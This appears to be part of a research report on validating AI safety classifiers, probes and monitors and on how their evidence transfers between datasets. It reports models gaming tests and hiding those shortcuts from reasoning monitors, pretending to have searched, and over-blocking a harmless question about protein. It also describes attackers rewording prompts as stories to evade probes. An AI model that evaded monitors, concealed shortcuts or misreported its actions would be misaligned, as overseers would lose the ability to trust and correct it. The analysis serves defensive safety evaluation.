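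Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per item, the expensive check costs 100, and the cheap check sends 5% of items to the expensive one. The average cost per item is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units, which is 94% less than running the expensive check on every item.

When the expensive check runs only on items that the cheap check flags, it can't catch anything the cheap check misses. If the cheap check catches 90% of unsafe items, the whole system catches at most 90%. If the expensive check would catch 95% by itself, the two together catch between 85% and 90%, depending on how much their misses overlap.

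When unsafe items are rare, nearly everything the cheap check passes on is safe, so the share of items it passes on nearly equals its false positive rate. We can use this to calculate how much extra checking a weak score causes. The table uses the same bell-curve assumptions as before.

| Correlation of the cheap score | Unsafe items passed on at a cost of 6 | Cost of passing on 90% of unsafe items |
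|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 56 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 26 |
| 0.83 | 90% | 6 |

If the correlation is 0.5, the operator must either miss 69% of the unsafe items at the start or give up more than half of the saving.

Anthropic's probes did much better than that on its test data. Putting the running-average probe or the retrained layer first cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Some combinations outperformed the strongest classifier alone, probably because the first check removed safe prompts that the strong classifier would have wrongly flagged. However, the red-teamers had been attacking other models and didn't know about these probes. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the probes against direct attacks before relying on them.

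### From test sets to live traffic

Anthropic's first system of this kind used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe its successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. One was a pair of language models. The first used a third as much compute per item as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per item, the pair uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first model accounts for 77% of that. Reducing the second model's compute would therefore have saved little. The researchers replaced the first model with a probe and combined another probe with the second model.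 The resulting system used an eighth as much compute.

They ran this final system on production traffic in shadow mode, where it scored conversations but took no action. It flagged 0.05% of them, so even if every flag was wrong, the false positive rate was only about 0.05%. This test doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many unsafe conversations went unflagged.

Anthropic relies on red-teaming to assess sensitivity. In over 1,700 hours, nobody found one method that made the protected model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. That is strong evidence about the people who tried, but it doesn't give a miss rate. Comparisons between systems are also uncertain because serious failures were rare. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the original design and 2 in 226,000 queries to one that checked each answer together with its prompt.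 The second rate is less than half the first, but we calculate that two equally secure systems would show a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

The 0.05% also describes one model's filter at one setting. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) reports that the new kind of filter went live early in 2026 and that Claude Fable 5, released that June, came with unusually strict ones. In the article's example, asking the model "What is protein?" caused the filter to switch the conversation to a less capable model. One example doesn't establish how often this happened to Fable's users, and neither does a figure published in January, before Fable's release.

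Anthropic has also published results for a monitor that flags conversations without blocking them. After Claude answers, the company adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation, which takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. The monitor has been running since June. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, it covers a large part of Claude's traffic, and flagged conversations go to offline review.

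If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of these flags would be correct. That would be too low for blocking people but may be fine for a review queue, especially as each flag comes with a priority and a short explanation. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which itself misses some harmful conversations. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so the true sensitivity could be higher or lower.

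### Predicting failure rates before release

To set a threshold before launch, an operator needs to know how often the new model will misbehave with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could have predicted this rate. They took conversations from the previous model's users, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same grader measured the rates in real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

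Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the scale is logarithmic, the predicted rates can still be far from the actual ones. If the actual rates typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, this correlation would still allow a typical error of almost threefold.

A better test is whether the simulation predicts a new model's rates of misbehaviour more accurately than the previous model's rates do. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The researchers froze these forecasts before looking at the GPT-5.4 results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

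The simulation was more useful when the rate of misbehaviour changed. For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did. It also predicted the direction of such changes correctly 92% of the time for the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests cover. Those tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models fail, were right 54% of the time.

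The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error remained when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, so they attributed it to differences between the simulated and real software rather than changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about a factor of 2.5.

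The same grader produced both rates, so its mistakes would largely be the same in each. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict its grader's results, which is slightly different from predicting how often the model misbehaves. The study also excludes business customers, the API and conversations with attached files.

Simulating conversations cannot reliably reveal very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Weapons filters are meant to catch roughly this kind of event, so their developers still need red-teaming.

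Companies without old conversations of their own can use public ones. The researchers repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time.

### A stopping rule with a limit on false alarms

The operator also has to turn a stream of scores into a decision. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple rule for this. A separate model scores the output after each step, with lower scores meaning less safe, and the monitor stops the output the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. Others have called this rule the CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control, the statistical method behind it.

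To set λ, the operator collects n safe outputs and chooses the largest false alarm rate to accept, ε. For any candidate threshold, let k be the number of those safe outputs that it would have stopped at any step. The rule takes the highest threshold that satisfies:

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With 100 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may stop at most four of them. Stopping five would meet the limit on this sample, but the rate on new outputs could easily exceed 5%, and the added 1s allow for that. With fewer than 19 safe outputs, no threshold satisfies a 5% limit.

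The rule accounts for false alarms accumulating over repeated checks because k counts whole outputs. The limit holds on average over many calibration sets, so a threshold set from an unlucky one can still produce too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps to the limit for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but it misses more unsafe outputs.

Both versions assume that new outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An operator can't count on this when users change their habits or the company changes the model. Some of Gao's thresholds for monitoring agents failed on new cases. Gao points out that such calibrated limits are older than language model monitors, and focuses instead on whether the underlying score supports the claims people make for it.

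The limit applies only to false alarms, so even a useless score can meet it by rarely raising an alarm. How many unsafe outputs the monitor catches depends on the score. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that with a false alarm limit of 20%, the monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in single exchanges, using a scoring model trained for that material. On conversations with red-teamers, scored by Llama Guard, it caught 32%. A more complicated method using the same scores caught 54% but raised its alarms much later.

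Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the model's own confidence in its words, a score that takes almost no extra computation, to catch wrong solutions to mathematics problems. At a limit of 30%, it caught about half of them, compared with over 90% for a separate scoring model. Stopping outputs at random would have caught about 30%.

### When people or training optimise against a score

A score usually reflects both the property that matters and other things that happen to go along with it, so choosing by the score favours both. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that looks safest on a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with actual safety. On average, the chosen version's score will be 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean, but its actual safety will be only 0.93 standard deviations better. Even if the developer is honest, the other half of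 the apparent improvement is luck.

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, to design probes. Some of the early gains came from lucky random starting values and shrank on the test data. When they also used AlphaEvolve to find better attacks, it began producing prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing answer as a success. They fixed this by counting a missing answer as a failure.

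Attackers optimise too, and they can reword a request while keeping its purpose. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as parts of stories, the share that the preferred probe missed rose from 8.6% to 42.5%. The share that a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed rose from 8.6% to 20.7%. The rewriting model made one attempt per attack and got no feedback from the probe. If an attacker made three attempts, each with an independent 42.5% chance of getting past the probe, at least one would succeed 81% of the time. But failed attempts give the operator a chance to notice the account, which is one reason to monitor users as well as single prompts.

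In a two-stage system, a small weakness in the cheap monitor can matter more than test results suggest, because attackers look for it and share what works, rather than coming across it by accident as ordinary users do.

Training can put even more optimisation pressure on a score. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor detects bad behaviour, training can reinforce either better behaviour or bad behaviour that is harder to detect, because both lower the penalty. Developers can't tell from the monitor's score which has happened.

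*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts included gaming a test instead of solving the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

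Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with open ones falling from 89 to 80 and silent ones rising from 11 to 46.

By the end of the run, the model wrote about shortcuts 61% less often, which would have looked like progress even though the problem had got worse. A screen that flagged every shortcut the model mentioned would have had a sensitivity of 89% at the start and 64% at the end. The run was small and not part of any production model, so these numbers may not apply elsewhere. It is fairly clear, though, that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, because in a comparable run where the penalty was computed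 without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but it does use what they find to repair training tasks. This seems sensible, but it still puts some pressure on the monitors, since Google will tend to repair the tasks where a model wrote about its shortcuts and leave those where it took shortcuts without mentioning them. Mowshowitz suggests that some kind of indirect pressure may be one reason models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

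## Carrying evidence from one evaluation substrate to another

Google and Anthropic can check their monitors against their own traffic. A company launching a new chat service has no traffic yet, so it will probably pick a filter that did well on a public set of labelled prompts and assume the filter will do about as well on its users' prompts. That assumption can be badly wrong. Google's simplest probe, for example, caught most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones.

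### From a test result to a decision

Exam designers have the same difficulty, because people use exam results to predict how candidates will perform outside the exam. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives an influential treatment, which regards validity as belonging to a particular use of a score. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* summarises the method in two stages: write down every inference between the score and the decision, then look for evidence for each one. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the subject, divides the chain into four steps. For the chat service they would look like this:

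| Step | What the company concludes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The recorded result for each test prompt is right | The labels are correct, and the software recorded what really happened |
| Generalisation | The filter would do as well on other prompts from the same collection | The test prompts are a fair sample, and there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on the company's users | Whatever the score responds to is related to harm in the same way in both places |
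| Decision | Blocking prompts above the threshold is worthwhile | The error rates hold in use, and the company can accept their costs |

Only the third step moves to a new substrate, and a larger test set from the same collection doesn't support that step. The fourth step also needs its own evidence. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, a study of a checklist for preparing surgical robots, found some support for the first three steps and concluded that trainers could use the checklist for feedback but not yet for accreditation. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that applying existing results with a new prevalence or decision rule is a new use, which those results don't automatically support.

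A chain of inferences can fail even when there is good evidence for each step. Reynolds explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026) that this happens when the outcome of one study isn't the starting point of the next. Suppose one study shows that a filter recognises harmful prompts, and another shows that services with fewer harmful answers get fewer complaints. Both may be right, but they don't show that the filter will reduce complaints, because neither connects harmful prompts to harmful answers. That connection can be weak, as it was when Luo and colleagues' filter mostly blocked requests that the model would have handled safely anyway.

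Reynolds suggests comparing the end of each study with the start of the next on five points: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. It isn't enough that both studies use a word such as "safety". In one of the paper's examples, companies advertised legal research software as free of hallucinations because of how they had built it, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

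### Ranking, thresholds, probabilities and meaning

A score can keep some of its properties on a new substrate and lose others. Its ranking transfers if unsafe cases still tend to score higher than safe ones. A threshold transfers if it still gives about the same sensitivity and false positive rate. Calibration transfers if the predicted probabilities still match how often cases are unsafe. The score keeps its meaning if it still responds to the property it was designed to measure.

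Luo and colleagues tested these separately in the second half of their study. They trained a version of their attention score on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails and measured how well it identified harmful intent in other material. WildJailbreak is a separate collection, and the other sets are altered versions of BeaverTails prompts that were not used in training. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. F1 combines sensitivity (S) and positive predictive value (P) as 2SP/(S + P), so it is 1 for a perfect screen.

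| Test material | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, old threshold | F1, threshold reset on the new material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered BeaverTails | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English round-trip translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
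| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| Encoded as unreadable text (three methods) | 0.498–0.517 | 0.684–0.746 | – | – |

Calibration suffered more than ranking. On WildJailbreak the score still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 85% of the time, but its probabilities were off by 37 percentage points on average. Part of this error came from a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. When the researchers weighted both sets so that half the cases were harmful, the calibration error still rose fourfold, from 0.036 to 0.149.

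The evidence that thresholds fail before rankings do is more mixed. Luo and colleagues base the claim on F1 falling further than AUROC, but F1 also falls when the ranking gets worse or harmful prompts become rarer. On WildJailbreak, F1 fell by 0.366, and resetting the threshold recovered only 0.105 of that. When the mix of cases was equalised, a threshold chosen on BeaverTails did almost as well on WildJailbreak as the best possible one (0.790 against 0.796). For another score they tried, the same comparison gave 0.420 against 0.725, so how well a threshold transfers depends heavily on the score.

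A test closer to how a screen would work gives stronger evidence. The researchers used 500 safe prompts to set a threshold that should flag 1% of safe prompts. It flagged 1.2% of new safe prompts from the same source. On WildJailbreak, it flagged only 0.2% of safe prompts, but it caught just 3% of unsafe ones, while a threshold set for WildJailbreak would have caught 25%. Someone who monitored only false alarms would have thought the screen was working better than planned.

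A score's ranking of cases tends to hold up better on a new substrate than its thresholds or probabilities, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. A uniform rise in scores makes the old thresholds and probabilities wrong but leaves the order unchanged. These errors are also easier to fix than a lost ranking, which neither a new threshold nor recalibration can restore. Resetting a threshold for a chosen false positive rate requires only a sample of safe cases from the new substrate, while recalibrating the probabilities needs labelled examples of both safe and unsafe cases.

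A correction fitted on the old substrate may not transfer either. Recalibrating the score on BeaverTails cut its calibration error from 0.045 to 0.009 there and from 0.366 to 0.146 on WildJailbreak. But the same recalibration raised the error from 0.041 to 0.171 on the round-trip translations, which had needed no correction.

Good results on the original material also don't show which score will transfer. Luo and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the same attention measurements, and all had an AUROC of about 0.98 on BeaverTails. Their average AUROCs across the altered sets were 0.55, 0.64 and 0.75. Earlier research that the paper cites found that testing on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data, instead of on a source left out of training, overstates AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points.

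The encoded prompts show that a score can have a high AUROC without detecting harm. When the researchers encoded only the harmful prompts, the attention score reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89, but it was detecting the encoding. A simple measure of how varied the characters were, which used no language model, reached at least 0.997, and the attention score dropped to chance when the researchers encoded the harmless prompts as well.

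### One filter on several datasets

The difficulty of the material matters even if a developer fits the score afresh to each dataset. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, built a filter from text embeddings. For each dataset they took its training examples, grouped the safe and the unsafe ones separately, and stored up to 300 group averages of each kind, which they call anchors. For a new prompt, the filter finds the ten nearest anchors of one kind and computes:

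U = −0.05 × log(average of e^((similarity − 1)/0.05))

U is low when the prompt is close to those anchors. The safety score is U for the unsafe anchors minus U for the safe ones. An anchor with 0.1 higher similarity gets about seven times the weight in the average, so the closest few anchors determine the result.

The last column of the table is our calculation, using the same bell-curve assumptions as before.

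| Dataset | What it contains | AUROC (95% interval) | Sensitivity at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Direct requests for harmful help | 0.987 (0.971–0.997) | 93% |
| BeaverTails | Prompts covering 14 kinds of harm | 0.769 (0.764–0.774) | 27% |
| XSTest | Unsafe requests, and safe ones that sound dangerous | 0.625 (0.546–0.704) | 12% |

HarmBench is probably the easiest because its requests resemble each other and therefore lie close together in the embedding. The paper doesn't state where the safe prompts in this test came from. If they were ordinary questions, the filter may mostly have had to distinguish harmful commands from everything else. In BeaverTails, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for illegal acts, which the paper describes as a mixture of five different things, to 0.96 for sexual content. The BeaverTails labels describe a model's response, while the filter was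 given only the prompt. Scoring the responses instead raised the results for the main kinds of harm by only 0.015 on average. XSTest is the hardest because its safe and unsafe prompts use similar words.

The average AUROC of the three datasets is 0.79, which would correspond to a sensitivity of about 31%. Only BeaverTails has a sensitivity close to that, and a service could expect it only if its traffic were an equal mixture of all three. Averaging over prompts instead gives 0.77, because BeaverTails supplies 98% of them. A homework service for history students, who ask about wars and poisonings, would probably get results closer to XSTest's.

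An average can also hide which filter suits a particular use. WildGuard, one of the safety judges discussed earlier, scored 0.98 on XSTest and 0.79 on HarmBench, whereas HoloAegis did better on HarmBench than on XSTest. The two tied at 0.96 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. WildGuard has the higher average across the three datasets (0.91 against 0.86), but HoloAegis was much better on HarmBench.

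When Li and colleagues had HoloAegis pass its uncertain cases to WildGuard, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.94 on XSTest but fell from 0.99 to 0.84 on HarmBench. A company that tested this rule only on XSTest would have adopted it and made its filter worse at catching direct harmful requests.

Each dataset had its own anchors, so these results do not test transfer. A company with no labelled traffic would have to take its anchors from elsewhere, and would probably do worse.

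### A score checked against its own data

*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) studied whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted, for example to decide which answers a person should review. Twenty models answered 452 two-option questions and chose after each one whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The screen labels a model Valid if it withdraws wrong answers measurably more often than right ones, Invalid if it shows a clear failure such as withdrawing nearly everything, and Indeterminate otherwise. Fifteen models were Valid, four were Indeterminate, and one, DeepSeek-R1, was Invalid because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers.

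Most of these verdicts were fragile even on the original questions. When Cacioli screened random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. The screen relies mainly on wrong answers, and good models give few. It takes at least 35 wrong answers to show that a model keeps them almost indiscriminately, and half the models gave fewer. This is a failure of the generalisation step, which comes before any move to another substrate.

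The next test used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, where the models stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Across the 20 models, how well withdrawals had tracked errors on the first set of questions was almost uncorrelated with how well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on MMLU (rank correlation −0.07). DeepSeek-R1, the model that failed the screen, had an AUROC of 0.77 on MMLU, while Gemma 3 12B, which passed, had 0.51.

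With only 20 models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, so a moderate relation remains possible. The questions and the way of asking for confidence also changed together. The way of asking may matter more. When Cacioli kept it the same and used a second, mostly different sample of MMLU questions, the models' AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88. Pass-or-fail verdicts transferred less well between the samples, agreeing for only 65% of models when the threshold for high confidence was 50 and for 90% when it was 95.

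The November 2026 version of Cacioli's paper also corrects earlier claims that the screen had been validated. Cacioli's earlier paper (2026), *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, compared the screen's verdicts with each model's AUROC for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROCs of Valid and Invalid models differed by 2.81 standard deviations (p = 0.002). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AUROC came from the same answers to the same questions as the verdicts, using the same keep-or-withdraw decisions and one further question about whether the model would bet on its answer.

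The two measures are close to being one measure. Let L be the share of wrong answers that the model keeps, and F the share of right answers that it withdraws. The screen's main index is F − (1 − L). For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is the average of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers withdrawn:

AUROC = [(1 − F) + (1 − L)]/2 = (1 − index)/2

Without the betting question, the AUROC is just the index on another scale. The earlier paper acknowledged that the AUROC and the index came from the same data. It tried to reduce the problem by screening on half the questions and computing the AUROC on the other half, and still found a difference of 1.77 standard deviations.

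Splitting the questions couldn't remove a mistake that affected both halves. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions, and the software had recorded each refusal as a wrong answer given with full confidence. This made the model look extremely unreliable on both the screen and the AUROC, so the two agreed. The earlier paper reported that R1's accuracy fell from 85% to 11% when restricted to its most confident answers. After the correction, accuracy stays near 98%.

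A reference standard can therefore make a score's mistakes look correct if the two share their inputs. New questions would have removed the chance errors they had in common, but not the software error. Only a reference that processed the answers separately, such as a person reading them, was likely to catch it. The same problem can arise when one judge model labels a score's training data and then grades the score on its test.

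### Five test suites and 26 small models

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 26 small models through five widely used safety suites and found that the models' ranking changed substantially from suite to suite. This suggests that the suites don't all measure the same thing. For example, Stablelm 2 1.6B had the best average on AirBench, whose prompts come from regulations and company policies, but was tied for twelfth on HarmBench.

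The paper lists each model's average score on three of the suites, from which we calculated the rank correlations:

| Pair of suites | Rank correlation, 26 models |
|---|---|
| AirBench and HarmBench | 0.72 |
| HarmBench and SALAD-Bench | 0.56 |
| AirBench and SALAD-Bench | 0.32 |

AirBench and HarmBench agree most, and they are also the two that share a judge, GPT-4o, and a grading scale of harmful (0), ambiguous (0.5) and safe (1). SALAD-Bench's judge gives a probability, which Shaik and colleagues converted into three grades with cutoffs chosen separately for each model. The same probability could therefore count as harmful for one model and ambiguous for another, which may explain some of the disagreement.

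Some of the agreement between AirBench and HarmBench may also reflect whether models can write a coherent answer, rather than how safe they are. Small models often produce answers that are neither refusals nor usable help, and the judge grades these as ambiguous. Five of the eight models with the most ambiguous answers on AirBench were also among the eight with the most on HarmBench.

Counting ambiguous answers differently can reverse a result. On AirBench, OPT-125M gave harmful answers 11% of the time, safe ones 8% and ambiguous ones 81%. It is the second-safest of the 26 models if ambiguous answers count as safe, and the least safe if they count as harmful. Probably neither ranking fairly describes a model that can't do what it is asked. Shaik and colleagues recommend reporting the ambiguous share separately. They also found that rankings were much steadier on Simple Safety Tests, a suite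 of 100 short, plainly dangerous prompts that drew few ambiguous answers.

BBQ, the fifth suite, measures social bias with multiple-choice questions. One model scored close to zero because it often began its answer with a word like "Okay" when the software expected a letter. Anyone who read only the final number would have mistaken this scoring failure for extreme bias.

### Comparing attack success rates

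The reference standard for a safety score is often an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A developer who combines evidence from several studies has to assume that their success rates mean the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this assumption is often false. They say that success rates can be compared only if the studies aim to estimate comparable quantities and each study measures its own quantity accurately.

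Their main example of the first problem is a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second had a single response per request. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 independent tries is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

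The same model could therefore have a success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on the number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified requests, at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best attack scored 88% with a slightly different judge. Much of the attack's apparent power may have come from the number of tries.

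A safety score that predicts whether a request gets a harmful answer on the first try may not predict whether it gets one within 50 tries. The first-try result depends on the request's average chance of getting a harmful answer, while the result over 50 tries depends mostly on whether that chance is close to zero or just small.

The second condition can fail because of the requests or the judge. One collection labelled ten requests about political activities as violations of company policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one clearly was. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high "success rate" on these requests mostly shows that a model answers acceptable questions. Even when a judge is equally accurate on two models, their reported rates may not be comparable. In an example from the paper, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the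 time on each, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%. By our calculation, this happens if the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of safe ones for the first model, and 76% and 16% for the second.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found the same differences in threat models, numbers of attempts and judges. They chose not to pool effects across incompatible outcomes. That seems right, because an average of success rates from such studies would depend mainly on which studies allowed more attempts.

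### How much agreement is worth

When a score works on several substrates, researchers usually take this as support for a general claim. The opposing view is that each substrate needs its own validation. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* takes this view of medical exams. It says that evidence of validity doesn't "travel" with a test and that assessors should collect it again for each new context, population or use. Gautam and colleagues apply a milder version of this idea in their rule that anyone who changes an audit's judge must repeat the tests.

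Nobody can follow the strict version completely, because every use of a test result extends it to cases that nobody has checked. A company that validates a filter on March's conversations and uses it on April's has to assume that the two months are similar enough. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) offers the more workable principle that broader conclusions depend on stronger conditions and need more evidence.

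A different weakness of the general claim is that people count substrates without asking how different they are. Luo and colleagues give an unusually clear example. Across 23 combinations of model, attack and judge, they found that harmfulness scores tend to rank successful attacks below failed ones. The result was clearly below chance in 12 combinations and clearly above it in none. But all 23 used requests from the same pool of 200, so their errors were related, and the researchers estimated that together they carried as much information as about 2.5 independent results.

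Adding more combinations of the same kind would hardly have helped. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. For 23 results to be worth 2.5, ρ must be about 0.38, and with that correlation even an unlimited number of results would be worth fewer than three. The finding survived this correction, since the pooled AUROC was 0.313 with an interval from 0.212 to 0.422. However, the interval says little about requests unlike those 200.

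Sharing judges or models also makes results less independent. Llama Guard was the main judge of whether attacks had worked, but it had also guided several of the automated attacks, so for those the paper treats only the other judges as independent. The panel studies of activation scores also shared some models, so a score that happened to suit the Llama family could do well in several of them.

Shared test designs are harder to notice. Luo and colleagues ran three tests that encoded only the harmful prompts, and the results agreed because all three left the harmless prompts readable. A fourth such test with another encoding would presumably have given the same result, but a single test that encoded both kinds of prompt showed that the conclusion was wrong.

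Agreement between substrates is most informative when they differ in the ways most likely to make the score fail. A filter trained on short English prompts with Llama Guard's labels could easily fail on long conversations in another language labelled by people, so a good result there would be strong evidence that the score carries over. Testing it on a fifth collection of short English prompts labelled by Llama Guard would add almost nothing. The new test also has to use the same definition of harm, because if both the material and the definition change, nobody will know which change caused a bad result.

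The two positions are also right about different properties of a score. A few good results on very different substrates can support the claim that a score ranks cases usefully in general, because ranking often holds when the material changes. They can't establish a threshold or a set of probabilities for a new service, because those depend on how the service's safe cases score and how rare its unsafe ones are. The company can learn this only from its own traffic.

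## The evidence to require before a score is used as a screen

James Wilson and Gunner Jungner set out rules for approving medical screening programmes in a 1968 report for the World Health Organization. *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2008) lists the report's ten criteria, only two of which concern the test itself. Most of the others concern whether a programme could do anything useful with the results, such as whether there is an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and an agreed policy on whom to treat. These carry over easily to safety scores, because a company gains nothing from scanning models if it has no way to check the ones that the scan flags.

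The UK National Screening Committee advises on British screening programmes. Its *Criteria for a population screening programme* require a known distribution of test values in the target population, an agreed cutoff, and randomised trials showing that the programme reduces illness or death. The programme's benefits must also outweigh its harms, which include false reassurance.

*Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) divides biomarker development into five phases. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for a safety score for each phase.

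| Phase | Cancer screening | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare tumours with healthy tissue to find leads | Compare the activations of original and abliterated models |
| 2 | Estimate error rates on people with and without diagnosed cancer | Estimate error rates on labelled prompts or on models whose behaviour is known |
| 3 | Test samples stored before diagnosis, and set the threshold | Score datasets or checkpoints before misbehaviour appears, and set the threshold |
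| 4 | Screen people and investigate the positives | Score live traffic and investigate the flags |
| 5 | Run a randomised trial to see whether screening saves lives | Randomly assign users to a service with or without the screen, and compare the harm |

Tests that do well in phase 2 often do worse in phase 3. At a 5% false positive rate, a blood test for prostate cancer caught about 80% of cancers at diagnosis, 60% two years before diagnosis, and 40% four years before. Most research on safety scores is still in the first two phases. Anthropic's shadow test of its filter on live traffic was a partial phase 4 study, and none of the scores described so far has had a phase 5 trial.

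Parts of the medical model don't fit here. Attackers reword their requests when a service adopts a new filter, whereas a tumour doesn't change its chemistry in response to a new test. A company may also replace its language model within months, before a slow sequence of studies could finish.

Other parts of this evidence are easier to collect for language models. Grading unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns but injures nobody, whereas doctors can't biopsy healthy people to measure how many cancers a test missed. Random assignment is also simpler, but a trial must still be large. Pepe and colleagues calculate that a trial needs about 650 deaths to detect a 20% reduction. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a harmful answer, a similar trial of a filter would need over 700,000 graded conversations.

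### Nine conditions

Medicine also has a standard for reporting these studies. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a test's accuracy should report, and *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the list to tests that use AI. Papers don't always follow such checklists. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 papers in one radiology journal and found that fewer than 20% explained their sample size or gave the basic table of test results against true diagnoses.

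Together with the failures that researchers have found in safety scores, these standards suggest nine conditions for a screen.

1. Name the decision and the unit. "Detects unsafe content" is too vague to test. "Blocks a prompt if this model would give a harmful answer" says what counts as an error, and for Luo and colleagues' filter it changed the sensitivity from 35% to 15%.

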